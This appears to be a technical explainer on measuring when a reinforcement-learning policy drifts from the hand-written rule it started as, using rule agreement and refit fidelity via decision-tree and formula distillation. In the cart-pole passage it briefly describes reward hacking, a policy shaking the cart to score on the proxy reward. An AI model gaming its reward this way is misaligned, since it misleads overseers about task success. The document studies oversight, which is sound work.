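# Tracking When a Learned Policy Stops Being Explainable by the Simple Rule It Began As

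## A policy that starts as a readable rule

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes a situation, acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions earn more reward. It learns a policy, which is a function that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. Most modern policies are neural networks, which people can't read the way they would read a checklist.

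Some policies begin as a rule that an engineer wrote and that only half works, such as a small decision tree or a standard controller. Reinforcement learning then changes it. At the start of training, the policy is the rule or something close to it, and a person can explain every action it takes. After thousands of updates, that may no longer be true. An overseer who kept a copy of the rule could compare it with the policy throughout training and watch the fit decline. It is unclear whether that decline would give useful warning of failure, because people train these policies to improve on a rule that wasn't good enough, so some loss of fit is intended.

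### One rule for one cart

Cart pole is a standard practice problem. A pole stands hinged on a cart that runs along a short track. At each time step, the program takes one of two *actions*, pushing the cart left or right, to keep the pole from falling. The *state*, meaning everything the program observes at one moment, is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and turning speed. Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, use a one-line rule for this problem as their running example: if the cart is right of centre, move left; otherwise, move right.

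That line is already a complete policy, since it gives an action for every possible state. It is also about the smallest possible decision tree, with one test (is the position greater than zero?) and two leaves, each holding an action. A larger tree chains tests together, and each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf. *SPOT* (2025), which presents a method for finding good trees, gives two reasons why a small tree counts as readable: a person can follow the path by hand, and each test makes sense on its own. Both reasons depend on size, so researchers often use the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability, as *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) does.

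The *return* is the total reward a policy collects in one attempt, or episode. If the reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, the return is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Cart pole gives one point for each step before the pole falls or the cart runs off the track, so the return without discounting is the number of steps survived. The usual version of the task stops at 500 steps.

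Training pushes that number up, but it may not capture what the owner wants. Suppose the cart carries something fragile, so the owner wants the pole upright and the cart steady. A policy that shakes the cart violently from side to side could still collect all 500 points. The points are the *proxy reward*, which is used in training, and an upright pole on a steady cart is the *true reward*. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward, and it is the failure an overseer would most want to know about in advance.

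The one-line rule does poorly on either reward because it doesn't take the pole into account. If the pole is toppling to the right, the cart has to move right to get back underneath it, but the rule sends the cart left whenever the cart is right of centre. So a policy that learns to balance the pole has to break the rule often.

To follow that change, an overseer keeps a frozen copy of the *starting rule* and saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the policy at particular points in training. The overseer can then measure how often a checkpoint agrees with the frozen rule, or fit a new rule to the checkpoint, which is called *distillation*. Distillation involves running the policy, recording the action it takes in each state, and training a small tree to reproduce those choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such an interpretable substitute for an opaque policy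 a surrogate model. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) performs the distillation with DAgger, an algorithm that also collects training states from the tree's own runs.

### Compiling the rule into a network

Ordinary decision trees are awkward to train by reinforcement learning. The usual methods adjust every parameter slightly in whichever direction raises the return. But a tiny shift in the threshold of a yes-or-no test leaves the answer unchanged for almost every state, so the return doesn't show which way to move it. In 1999, Suárez and Lutsko replaced the hard test with a smooth one that sends an input partly down one branch and partly down the other, as Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) recount in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*.

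Silva and Gombolay's ProLoNets use the same device to turn a person's rule into a network that behaves roughly like the rule before any training. Each test becomes a node with the formula

$$D = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(w \cdot x - c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $w$ is a list of weights (one for each input), $c$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how steep the test is. The output $D$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the input that goes down the "yes" branch. As $\alpha$ grows, the node approaches the hard test.

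For the one-line rule, the test concerns the first input only, so $w = (1, 0, 0, 0)$. The centre of the track is at zero, so $c = 0$. The "yes" leaf holds $(1, 0)$, which means all weight on left, and the "no" leaf holds $(0, 1)$. Now take the state $x = (2, 1, 0, 3)$: the cart is two units right of centre and moving right, and the pole is upright but turning quickly. Then $w \cdot x - c = 2$, and with $\alpha = 1$ the node gives $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. The network mixes its leaves in that proportion:

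$$0.88 \times (1, 0) + 0.12 \times (0, 1) = (0.88,\ 0.12).$$

It prefers left, as the rule demands.

The text of Silva and Gombolay's paper passes this mixture through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Their worked example stops at 0.88 and 0.12, before the softmax, and the paper's step-by-step algorithm also leaves it out. The algorithm is coherent without it because the mixture already sums to one. But the code that Silva released does apply the softmax to the policy's output, which changes 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.68 and 0.32. Even if the cart were infinitely far to the right, the probability of left would be only $e/(e+1) = 0.73$. The softmax never changes which action is most probable, so the network's preferred action is still the rule's. However, a network that draws its actions at random from these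 probabilities will choose a different action from the rule's at least 27% of the time before any training.

When a tree has more than one test, the network built from it can even prefer a different action. The cart-pole tree in Silva's code is larger than the one-line rule, with eleven tests and twelve leaves, and it also tests the pole. Take nearly the same state as before, but with the pole leaning right by 0.05 radians (about three degrees). The crisp tree chooses "right", but the network, with the code's starting values, gives 0.53 for left and 0.47 for right before the softmax. This happens because pole angles are tiny numbers. With $\alpha = 1$, a test of whether the pole leans left returns close to one half for any angle the pole can have without falling, so the direction of the lean barely affects the network's output. A larger $\alpha$ would fix this. Agreement with the rule may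 therefore be below 100% at the first checkpoint, and an overseer can learn little from later readings without a record of the first.

Training then adjusts the weights, the thresholds, the steepness and the contents of the leaves. The tree can also grow. In the released code, a deeper copy trains alongside the main tree, and the program replaces a leaf in the main tree with two from the copy when the two together are clearly more decisive than the original.

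None of this guarantees that the trained tree stays readable. After some updates the weight vector of the first node might be $(0.9, 0.2, -0.4, 0.1)$, and the node would then test a blend of all four inputs. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) measured this blending in trees that use the same node formula. A cart-pole tree trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every evaluation episode, but its nodes effectively used 2.94 of the four inputs on average. In a small Pac-Man game the average was 9.46 of fourteen. A penalty on blending reduced these averages to 1.62 and 1.96 with no loss of success. Yang ran only two random seeds for each task, and the trees started from random values instead of a rule, so the results show that training can produce blended nodes but don't measure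 drift from a readable start.

Silva and colleagues tried to recover a readable tree after training. They kept only the heaviest input at each node, turned the smooth test back into a hard one and let each leaf name a single action. On cart pole this cost almost nothing: the average return went from 500 to 499.5. On lunar lander, where the program has to set a small craft down gently, it went from 97.9 to −88. The trained network on lunar lander had the shape of a tree, and the obvious crisp version of that tree was useless. (Some other crisp tree might have done better. Theirs was one quick way of simplifying, with no search for the best fit.)

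### What training gained in StarCraft II

Silva and Gombolay posted the first version of their paper in February 2019 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2021. Their comparisons with the neural networks of the time are weak evidence about current systems, but their results still show how much a policy can gain by moving away from a rule that somebody wrote down.

The largest test was the full game of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and attack. The policy played against the game's built-in opponents. In the released code, it has 194 inputs and 44 possible actions. The network built from the rule won 14.1% of its games at the easiest level before training and 100% after. At the level labelled "hard", its win rate rose from 10.7% to 26%.

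An alarm that treated any change in the policy as failure would have stopped all of this at the first update. Drift, the growth in distance between the policy and its starting rule, therefore does not by itself count as failure. This is even clearer with a code option that deliberately damages the rule before training by flipping the signs of some weights, thresholds and leaf values, because a policy that starts from a damaged rule should move away from it.

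It is harder to say how far the winning policies moved from the rule, because Silva and Gombolay did not measure how often the trained network still chose the rule's action. An appendix does track drift in three smaller tasks, but it uses the squared difference between the trained and original parameters, which is a poor substitute for agreement in actions. Doubling $w$ and $c$ in the node formula and halving $\alpha$ changes the parameters a lot but leaves the node's output the same. Shifting only $c$, from 0 to 0.1, hardly changes the parameters but flips the preferred action for every cart position between 0 and 0.1, where a well-balanced cart may spend much of its time.

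The starting win rate of 14.1% also needs care, because it measures a noisy version of the rule. For tasks with many inputs, Silva's code keeps the three most probable actions and draws one of them at random. With the leaves at their starting values, the top action is drawn at most 58% of the time. No figure exists for the rule played strictly, and the documentation for CORE Robotics Lab's *ProLoNets*, a later release of the code, lists the rule-only agent as unavailable in the full game. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the network choosing the actions the rule already favoured more often, which would appear as drift in the probabilities but not in the preferred action. The cart-pole example gives a clearer argument, because its one-line rule ignores the pole and would fail however strictly it was followed.

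Silva and Gombolay also had non-experts supply the starting rules, and the resulting networks earned over 80% more reward than the baselines before training and over 60% more after it. Yang cites later work by Tambwekar and colleagues (2023) that goes further by turning instructions in ordinary language into a starting tree.

ProLoNets are the closest match in the literature to what an overseer would face, a trainable policy that starts as a rule a person wrote and can read. However, the experiments do not measure when the policy stops being explainable by that rule.

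### Imitating a rule, or correcting it

One way to start from a rule is to compile it into a neural network, which can be done exactly. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Learning based on Completely Behavior Cloning*, began with a model predictive controller, which plans ahead with a model of the system before each action. They rewrote the controller as a piecewise affine function (a different linear formula in each region of the state space) and expressed that function as a neural network. The conversion needs no training and loses no performance. The network initially matches the controller exactly, although a function with a great many pieces may be no easier to read than the network.

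The most common alternative is imitation. The engineer runs the rule, records its state and action pairs, and trains an ordinary network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The engineer then trains the network further with reinforcement learning. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes this sequence, with demonstrations of any kind in place of the rule, as standard practice in fields from robotics to language.

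The copy is usually imperfect because its errors compound. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to Learn High-Level Policies on the ATRIAS Biped* (2018), a study of a two-legged robot, explains that a small mistake takes the copy into a state the recordings do not cover, where it is more likely to make another. In that study, the original controller walked steadily on flat ground but struggled on rough ground, so the engineers wanted the policy to depart from it there. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* adds that a copy trained in the ordinary way can fail to cover some of the demonstrator's actions, which hampers later training because a policy cannot learn the value of actions it never tries.

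When a policy starts by imitating a rule, errors in the initial copy are hard to tell apart from changes made later by reinforcement learning. If a checkpoint disagrees with the rule in 8% of states, some of that disagreement may be copying error from before reinforcement learning began. Silva and Gombolay compared ProLoNets, which are compiled from the rule, with LOKI, an existing method that imitates the same rule and then switches to reinforcement learning. They found that the ProLoNets reached better policies.

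The remaining approach leaves the rule alone and trains a correction on top of it. Engineers call this residual learning. In the algorithm of *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), the robot executes

$$u'_t = u_t + \pi_H(s_t),$$

where $\pi_H(s_t)$ is the action of a fixed, hand-engineered controller in state $s_t$ and $u_t$ is the output of the learned policy plus some random noise for exploration. Only the learned part changes. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, tried a similar scheme on six simulated robot tasks with difficulties such as noisy sensors and badly calibrated controllers. The corrections improved substantially on the original controllers, and the combination could do long tasks with rare rewards on which reinforcement learning alone failed.

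Drift is unusually easy to see in such a system. If the controller calls for a force of 3.0 and the robot applies 2.8, the drift in that state is 0.2, with no fitting required. Engineers can also keep the drift small at first. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), which traces the idea of adding a learned correction to a fixed controller back to 1988, reports that some methods start the correction network at zero so that the whole system matches the controller. It also describes Policy Decorator, which caps the size of the correction. In *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021), the correction stays at zero for the first million time steps while the program learns only to estimate how well the plain controller performs.

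Even when each correction is capped, many small corrections in one direction can carry a robot somewhere the controller would never have taken it. The correction also comes from an opaque network. The controller stays readable, but it explains less of the behaviour as the corrections grow. In recent robotics, the fixed base policy is often unreadable too. *Res-HIL* (2026), which uses human interventions to teach the correction network where the base policy fails, lists several methods that add a correction to a policy learned from demonstrations, so neither part is a readable rule.

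### Two questions about the same policy

"The policy no longer fits the rule" can mean two things, and they call for different responses.

One is that the policy no longer does what its starting rule would do. *Rule agreement* measures this: the share of states in which the current policy picks the same action as the frozen starting rule. For a starting rule $\rho$, a checkpoint $\pi_k$ and $N$ test states,

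$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi_k(s_i) = \rho(s_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. When the policy gives probabilities, $\pi_k(s_i)$ stands for its most probable action. If the two match in 930 of 1,000 states, rule agreement is 93%.

The other possibility is that no rule of that size describes the policy any longer. *Refit fidelity* measures this by fitting the best tree of a fixed size, say two leaves, to the checkpoint's choices. The score is how often the tree matches the checkpoint on held-out states, meaning states not used in the fitting.

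In the cart example, suppose training replaces the original rule with "if the pole leans right, move right; otherwise, move left". Rule agreement drops sharply, because the old rule depended on the cart and the new one depends on the pole. Refit fidelity stays at 100%, because the new rule also has one test and two leaves. The overseer has lost the old explanation but can get a new one by refitting. A person can then read the new rule to judge whether it is a good one, which is a separate question.

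| | High refit fidelity | Low refit fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| **High rule agreement** | The policy still moves left when the cart is right of centre, in nearly every state. The old explanation holds. | The policy still follows its starting rule, but the fitting procedure fails to find that rule. This points to a fault in the measurement. |
| **Low rule agreement** | The policy now follows the pole: lean right, move right. The old explanation fails and an equally short new one works. | The policy weighs position, velocity, angle and turning speed together. No tree with two leaves describes it. |

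The top right cell should be empty. If the starting rule has no more leaves than the size limit allows, it is one of the candidates in the refit, so the best candidate must match the policy at least as often as the starting rule does on the same states. Refit fidelity can then fall below rule agreement only if the fitting used too few states, the two measurements used different states, or the fitting procedure missed the best tree. Missing the best tree is a real risk because the usual procedures are greedy, choosing one test at a time and never going back. *SPOT* points out that they may perform arbitrarily poorly in some cases. Suppose a policy moves left when the cart's position and velocity have the same sign and right when they differ. A tree with three tests and four leaves captures it exactly. But if the four sign combinations are equally common, neither sign test alone predicts the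 action better than a coin toss, so a greedy procedure may not choose either one first. A simple fix is to add the starting rule to the list of candidates and keep whichever tree best matches the policy on the fitting states.

The two measures also respond differently to the training method. Yang cites a method by Vos and Verwer (2024) that optimises hard decision trees directly. A policy trained this way is a hard decision tree at every checkpoint, so if its size stays fixed, a rule of that size always describes it perfectly, even though rule agreement can fall to zero. With an ordinary neural network that began by imitating a rule, both measures can fall.

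### What a useful warning has to do

Neither number can serve as a warning yet. Rule agreement of 70% describes a policy, but it predicts a bad outcome only if policies at 70% tend to turn out badly. A usable warning signal has to meet three requirements.

A fall in rule agreement is useful as an early warning when the true reward is slow or expensive to observe and agreement falls before failures appear, while the proxy reward is still rising. If agreement falls at the same checkpoint at which the robot starts dropping parcels, the dropped parcels already reveal the problem.

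A measure of how far a policy has departed from its starting rule has to miss few failures. A policy can follow the rule and still fail, for instance because the rule was bad or the world has changed. It can also depart from the rule in 1% of states and cause all its damage there, which an average over states will barely show.

The signal also has to raise few false alarms, which is difficult because successful training changes a policy too, as in the StarCraft II results. Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 checkpoints, of which 20 come from runs that are going wrong. Even a signal that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags only 5% of the healthy checkpoints would produce 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. Nearly three in four alarms would then lead someone to investigate a policy that is only improving.

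## Turning each training checkpoint back into a rule

To measure refit fidelity, an overseer has to fit a new rule to every checkpoint in the same way, because otherwise the score can change when the policy hasn't. Researchers developed most of the available methods to explain or replace a finished neural network with a small decision tree. Those networks did not start from a readable rule, so the results show how well small rules can copy trained policies, but not how a policy departs from a rule that once described it.

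### Collecting the right states

The simplest kind of distillation, called behaviour cloning, fits the tree only to states from the checkpoint's own runs. The same method can start a network off by training it to imitate a rule, but here the tree is trained to imitate the network.

Fitting a decision tree to a checkpoint's recorded behavior often fails because the tree's errors compound, as they do when a network imitates a rule. If a cart-pole checkpoint never lets the pole lean more than two degrees, a slightly cruder tree may let it reach five, an angle for which the tree has no examples.

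Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a worst-case bound on how much worse a student can perform than its teacher. If the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the teacher visits, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and an episode lasts $T$ steps, then the student's total penalty can exceed the teacher's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. With $T = 500$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the student averages one mistake every two episodes in the states the teacher visits, yet its extra penalty per episode can reach 250. The bound grows with the square of $T$ because one mistake can raise the penalty on every later step.

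Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to a checkpoint, it goes like this:

1. Run the checkpoint and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the checkpoint's preferred action.
3. Fit a tree of the chosen size to these pairs.
4. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
5. Label those states with the action the checkpoint would have taken there.
6. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit a fresh tree to the whole collection, and go back to step 4.
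7. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that best matches the checkpoint on a validation set. Score it on a separate set of held-out states.

In the cart example, the five-degree states enter the collection in the second round, each labelled with the push the checkpoint would have given. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the fifth step as an expert reviewing the learner's action in each state and correcting it where they disagree. Here the expert is a saved program, which can label a hundred thousand states much faster than a person could. Running a bad early tree on a physical robot would be less practical, so step 4 usually needs a simulator.

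The guarantee also improves if the teacher can recover quickly from the student's mistakes. If $\epsilon$ is now the disagreement on the states the student visits, the student loses at most $uT\epsilon$ more reward than the teacher, where $u$ is the most reward a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, $u$ might be 3, and the 250 above becomes 1.5. If one wrong push makes the pole fall and forfeits the rest of the episode, $u$ can be close to 500, which brings the bound back to about 250.

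DAgger is also limited by the kind of student it trains, so if no four-leaf tree copies the checkpoint, DAgger won't find one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) acknowledge in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* that the proof assumes a convex loss, which decision trees don't have. The method is therefore a sensible heuristic for trees, without the proof's guarantee.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, raise a different objection, which is that the teacher might never reach some of the states DAgger adds, yet those states still affect the tree's structure. This matters a good deal when an overseer is limited to four leaves, because a leaf used to recover from the tree's own mistakes can't be used to describe the checkpoint. The practical answer is to score the tree separately on held-out states from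 the checkpoint's runs and from the tree's runs. The first score measures how well the tree describes what the checkpoint normally does.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement alike. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees small enough for a solver to prove properties of them, and found that DAgger's were much larger than necessary. Their method, VIPER, is DAgger with a weight on each state. (They call the general version, which works for students other than trees, Q-DAgger.)

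The weight uses two quantities. $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the teacher from then on. $V(s)$ is the return from following the teacher throughout. The weight is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the loss from taking the worst available action once. If the pole is upright and still, $V$ might be 480 and the worse push might lead to 478, giving a weight of 2. If the pole is toppling, $V$ might be 400 and the wrong push might lead to 10, giving a weight of 390. VIPER draws a new training set from the collection in proportion to these weights, so the toppling state turns up 195 times as often, and then fits an ordinary tree.

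Bastani and colleagues also construct a small problem in which choosing the student that matches the teacher's actions most often gives the wrong result. As episodes get longer, the share of states in which one student disagrees with the teacher approaches zero, but one of its mistakes is critical and it gets no reward. Another student disagrees in a fixed share of states, yet its return is within one point of the teacher's. The weighted loss ranks them correctly. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967.

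An overseer who wants to describe a policy has reason to be wary of these weights. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods like VIPER favour students that earn a high return over students that copy the teacher. They report that VIPER's explanations held only about 40% of the time on one StarCraft II task. The weighted loss still rewards matching the teacher, but a small tree can't do so in every state, and the weights determine in which states it fails to.

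VIPER's state weights can also change between two checkpoints that prefer the same action in every state. This can happen when the training algorithm doesn't produce $Q$, because VIPER then substitutes the logarithm of each action's probability. A state gets a large weight when the policy gives some action a probability near zero, and action probabilities often move toward 0 or 1 during training.

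Plain DAgger does almost as well as VIPER when trees are small enough to read. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. On cart pole, where the maximum score is 500, trees at most five tests deep earned 457 with VIPER and 446 with DAgger, and trees eight deep earned 480 and 476. On lunar lander, DAgger was slightly ahead at both depths. Because refit fidelity counts matched actions, it makes sense to fit with the unweighted method and use VIPER's weights only to judge which disagreements lose the most reward.

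### Keeping the checkpoints comparable

The easiest way to miss drift is to let the tree grow. Standard tree-fitting software, left at its default settings, often keeps splitting until each leaf holds a single action. A network that has become much more complicated then gets a much larger tree, and the fidelity score barely moves. Here is how that could look, with invented numbers:

| Updates so far | Fidelity of the best 4-leaf tree | Leaves needed for 95% fidelity |
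|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 6 |
| 5,000 | 81% | 40 |

An overseer whose software picks whatever size reaches 95% would see 95% at every checkpoint and conclude that the policy was still explainable. Only the last column would show the drift. Either column works as a record, as long as one quantity stays fixed while the other varies. Real trees can get too large for anyone to read. Bastani and colleagues copied a controller for a simulated running robot with a tree of 9,757 nodes, which earned 4,014 points to the network's 4,189.

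It helps to fit trees of several fixed sizes at every checkpoint, because a single small tree may stop fitting the policy early in training and then reveal little about later changes. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) used trees limited to 5, 10 and 20 splits. The overseer also has to decide how to measure size. Limiting the number of leaves limits the total amount to read, while limiting the depth limits the work of following one decision. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately because working out one action doesn't require reading the whole tree.

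The sample budget should be set in states rather than episodes. A checkpoint that survives 50 steps supplies 50 states per episode, while one that survives 500 steps supplies 500. With a fixed number of episodes, the trees for later checkpoints would be trained on more data and fit better, which would hide some real drift. The number of DAgger rounds should also be the same for every checkpoint.

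The tree's input features have to stay the same across checkpoints, because a well-chosen feature can turn a complicated tree into a short one. If the overseer thinks of a better feature halfway through training, they need to refit the trees for all the earlier checkpoints with it.

Held-out states should come from whole episodes not used for fitting. Consecutive states in cart pole are nearly identical, so splitting an episode between fitting and testing means testing the tree on near-copies of the states it was fitted to. Using one fixed set of test states for every checkpoint shows whether the policy has become harder to describe in familiar situations. A fresh set from each checkpoint's own runs covers the situations the policy now reaches. A score that mixes the two sets can change just because the policy has started visiting different states.

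Each checkpoint also needs several refits, with different random seeds and different samples of states. If ten refits of one checkpoint score between 88% and 94%, a fall from 92% to 90% at the next checkpoint is within the variation between refits. If the overseer keeps only the best refit, every checkpoint needs the same number of refits, because the best of ten tends to score higher than the best of three.

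### Formulas for continuous actions

Cart pole as described so far has two actions. Many controllers instead output a number, such as a force between −3 and 3. A tree can copy such a policy by storing one number in each leaf, but its output then changes in jumps, so it needs many leaves to match even a straight line closely.

Symbolic regression searches for a formula instead. The search combines inputs, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication, keeps the candidates that fit well, and varies them. A long enough formula can fit almost anything, so the search charges for length:

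$$\min_f \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(s_i) - \pi_k(s_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\,L(f).$$

The first term is the average squared difference between the formula's output and the checkpoint's, $L(f)$ is the number of symbols in the formula, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each symbol.

Suppose one candidate formula for a checkpoint that balances a pole is $10\theta + 2\omega$, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\omega$ its turning speed. It has 7 symbols, counting the multiplication signs, and an error of 0.040. Adding $0.5x$, where $x$ is the cart's position, brings it to 11 symbols and lowers the error to 0.030. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.001$ per symbol, the totals are 0.047 and 0.041, so the longer formula is chosen. At $\lambda = 0.005$ they are 0.075 and 0.085, so the shorter one is chosen. The policy hasn't changed, but an overseer who lowers $\lambda$ between checkpoints could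 wrongly conclude that it has started to use the cart's position. Recording the lowest error found at each length is safer, because it gives each checkpoint a curve that doesn't depend on $\lambda$.

Refit fidelity also needs a small change here, because two continuous outputs almost never match exactly. The overseer must either count the states where the outputs agree within a set tolerance, say 0.1 units of force, or report the error itself.

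Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to controllers for a 5G mobile network. Their system, DeRAN, fits a separate formula to each number the teacher network outputs, and keeps refitting the formulas to a rolling store of the teacher's recent decisions. It earned 78% of the teacher's reward on the continuous task of dividing radio capacity among types of traffic, and 87% on a task with discrete actions, where it used if–then rules. Both figures are for the whole system, which also corrects actions that would break network constraints. The formulas use a few quantities that engineers defined in advance, such as channel quality and the load on a slice of the mobile network, instead of raw measurements, so much of their readability comes from the choice of inputs.

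Formulas can also produce discrete actions. Wang and colleagues studied simulated creatures that move around a grid eating grass, with small neural networks that evolved over generations. For one creature, the search returned

$$\operatorname{argmax}(\text{grass left},\ \text{grass up},\ \text{grass right},\ \text{age}),$$

where argmax gives the position of the largest number in the list. The creature goes toward the most grass among the first three directions, or goes down if its age (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) is larger than all three. The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 inputs. Those inputs were random numbers, though, and not situations the creature had met, so the match in its actual life could be better or worse.

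### How much small students lose

Kohler and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with roughly 40,000 distilled policies. About 35,000 were for classic control problems such as cart pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games in which the state lists the objects on screen. They wrote behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger as one algorithm with different settings. One round gives behaviour cloning, more rounds give DAgger, and adding the weights gives Q-DAgger. Each run could use 50,000 or 100,000 samples in total. The 15 kinds of student covered small trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, linear rules and small neural networks.

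DAgger beat behaviour cloning on both the classic problems and the robots. The students almost always matched their teachers on the classic problems, but on average they fell short on the robots and the Atari games, even with the best imitation method for each. The number of inputs mattered, since some fairly readable students could solve Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180.

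These results are average returns across very different kinds of students, so they don't show how often a student chose its teacher's action. They still suggest that on a hard task, an overseer should expect a small rule to fit poorly even when nothing has gone wrong.

Marton and colleagues looked more closely at what the conversion costs. Their own method, SYMPOL, trains a tree directly, and they wanted to know what the usual route loses by comparison. They trained neural networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and then distilled each one into a tree with a version of DAgger. Higher is better throughout, including for the negative scores:

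| Task | Network | Tree, depth 5 | Tree, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −72 | −97 | −75 |
| Mountain car (rock a car out of a valley) | 95 | 97 | 96 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −197 | −150 |
| Pendulum (swing up and hold) | −191 | −1,251 | −854 |

The distilled trees lose little performance on the first three tasks and nearly all of it on the last two. The depth-8 trees averaged 292 nodes, which already made them hard to read. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes the general point that when a tree approximates the teacher poorly, the extracted policy also performs poorly. Marton and colleagues also plotted the distilled tree's return against the network's during training. An overseer would do nearly the same thing, but would measure agreement instead of return.

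On the pendulum task, SYMPOL's own trees scored −323 with about 56 nodes, while the distilled depth-5 trees scored −1,251 with about 62. A small tree can therefore handle the pendulum reasonably well, but the distilled trees couldn't reproduce the network's policy. A bad score after distillation is evidence about one policy and one fitting method, and the task itself may still be simple.

Two policies can earn the same return even though one is much harder to convert into a tree. Marton and colleagues repeated their experiment with A2C, an older training algorithm, and the networks scored a perfect 500 on cart pole, as PPO's had. But the depth-8 trees distilled from the A2C networks scored only 223, compared with 476 for those distilled from PPO's. Marton and colleagues suggest that A2C may leave a policy less settled and harder to copy, but say they haven't confirmed this.

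Starting from a tree-shaped network doesn't remove the problem either. Silva and colleagues converted their smooth cart-pole tree into a crisp one with almost no loss, but when Marton and colleagues tried the same kind of conversion, the return fell from 500 to 128.

### Matching the return without matching the actions

Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, distilled a network that balances a pole by applying a continuous force. Instead of using DAgger, they added random noise to the network's actions while recording, so the data included near-failures and the network's recoveries from them. The resulting tree, at most seven tests deep, matched the network's return by keeping the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes.

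The network controls the cart with small, smooth corrections, while the tree switches rapidly between pushing one way and pushing the other. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this rapid switching could wear out real hardware. If the cart carried something fragile, the tree would be a bad policy despite being a "perfect" copy of a good one. An overseer who accepted the tree because of its return would have the wrong description of how the network behaves.

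This was a student seminar project on a simple task, and its figure of about ±0.5 radians for the pole's swing can't be right, because an episode counts as a failure at ±0.209. The rapid switching appears separately, in the record of forces, and would be expected from a tree that can only output a fixed set of values.

A student tree can also score higher than the teacher policy it copies. In Li and colleagues' experiments on acrobot, the teacher averaged −102.0, while trees of every size fitted by behaviour cloning averaged between −93.6 and −82.4. Such a tree must act differently from its teacher in at least some states.

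Two trees can also match a policy's actions equally well and earn very different returns. In Pong, Li and colleagues report equivalent fidelity for a tree that VIPER fitted using only the teacher's states, but that tree scored −7.6, while full VIPER scored a perfect 21. Presumably a few disagreements in important states caused the gap. Refit fidelity has to measure agreement in actions, because that shows whether the tree describes the checkpoint. The tree's return shows whether the remaining disagreements matter for the task.

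### What a fall in refit fidelity can mean

Suppose the best four-leaf tree found for an early checkpoint matches 99% of its actions, but the best one found for a later checkpoint matches only 81%. The policy may have become more complex, the fitting method may have failed, or the tree may lack a feature the policy relies on.

The fitting method is the easiest to check. The overseer labels the same states with a known four-leaf tree instead of the checkpoint and runs the same procedure, which should recover nearly all of the labels. If it recovers only 85%, a score of 81% for the checkpoint isn't evidence that the checkpoint is more complex than a four-leaf tree. The known trees should include harder ones, such as the tree from the previous section that depends on whether position and velocity have the same sign, because greedy methods can recover easy trees and fail on those.

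Repeating the extraction with a stronger search can also show whether a rule scores poorly because the search missed a better one. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even VIPER's trees don't achieve the best performance possible for their size. For formulas, Wang and colleagues compared two search methods on the same policies. One was a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate formulas, with up to 45 minutes per policy. The other was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on about 450,000 random formulas to produce a formula from examples of inputs and actions. The transformer took between about half a second and four seconds, and its formulas were more accurate on average than the genetic algorithm's at any time limit, though similar in length. The genetic algorithm's scores had therefore understated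 how well a short formula could describe the policies.

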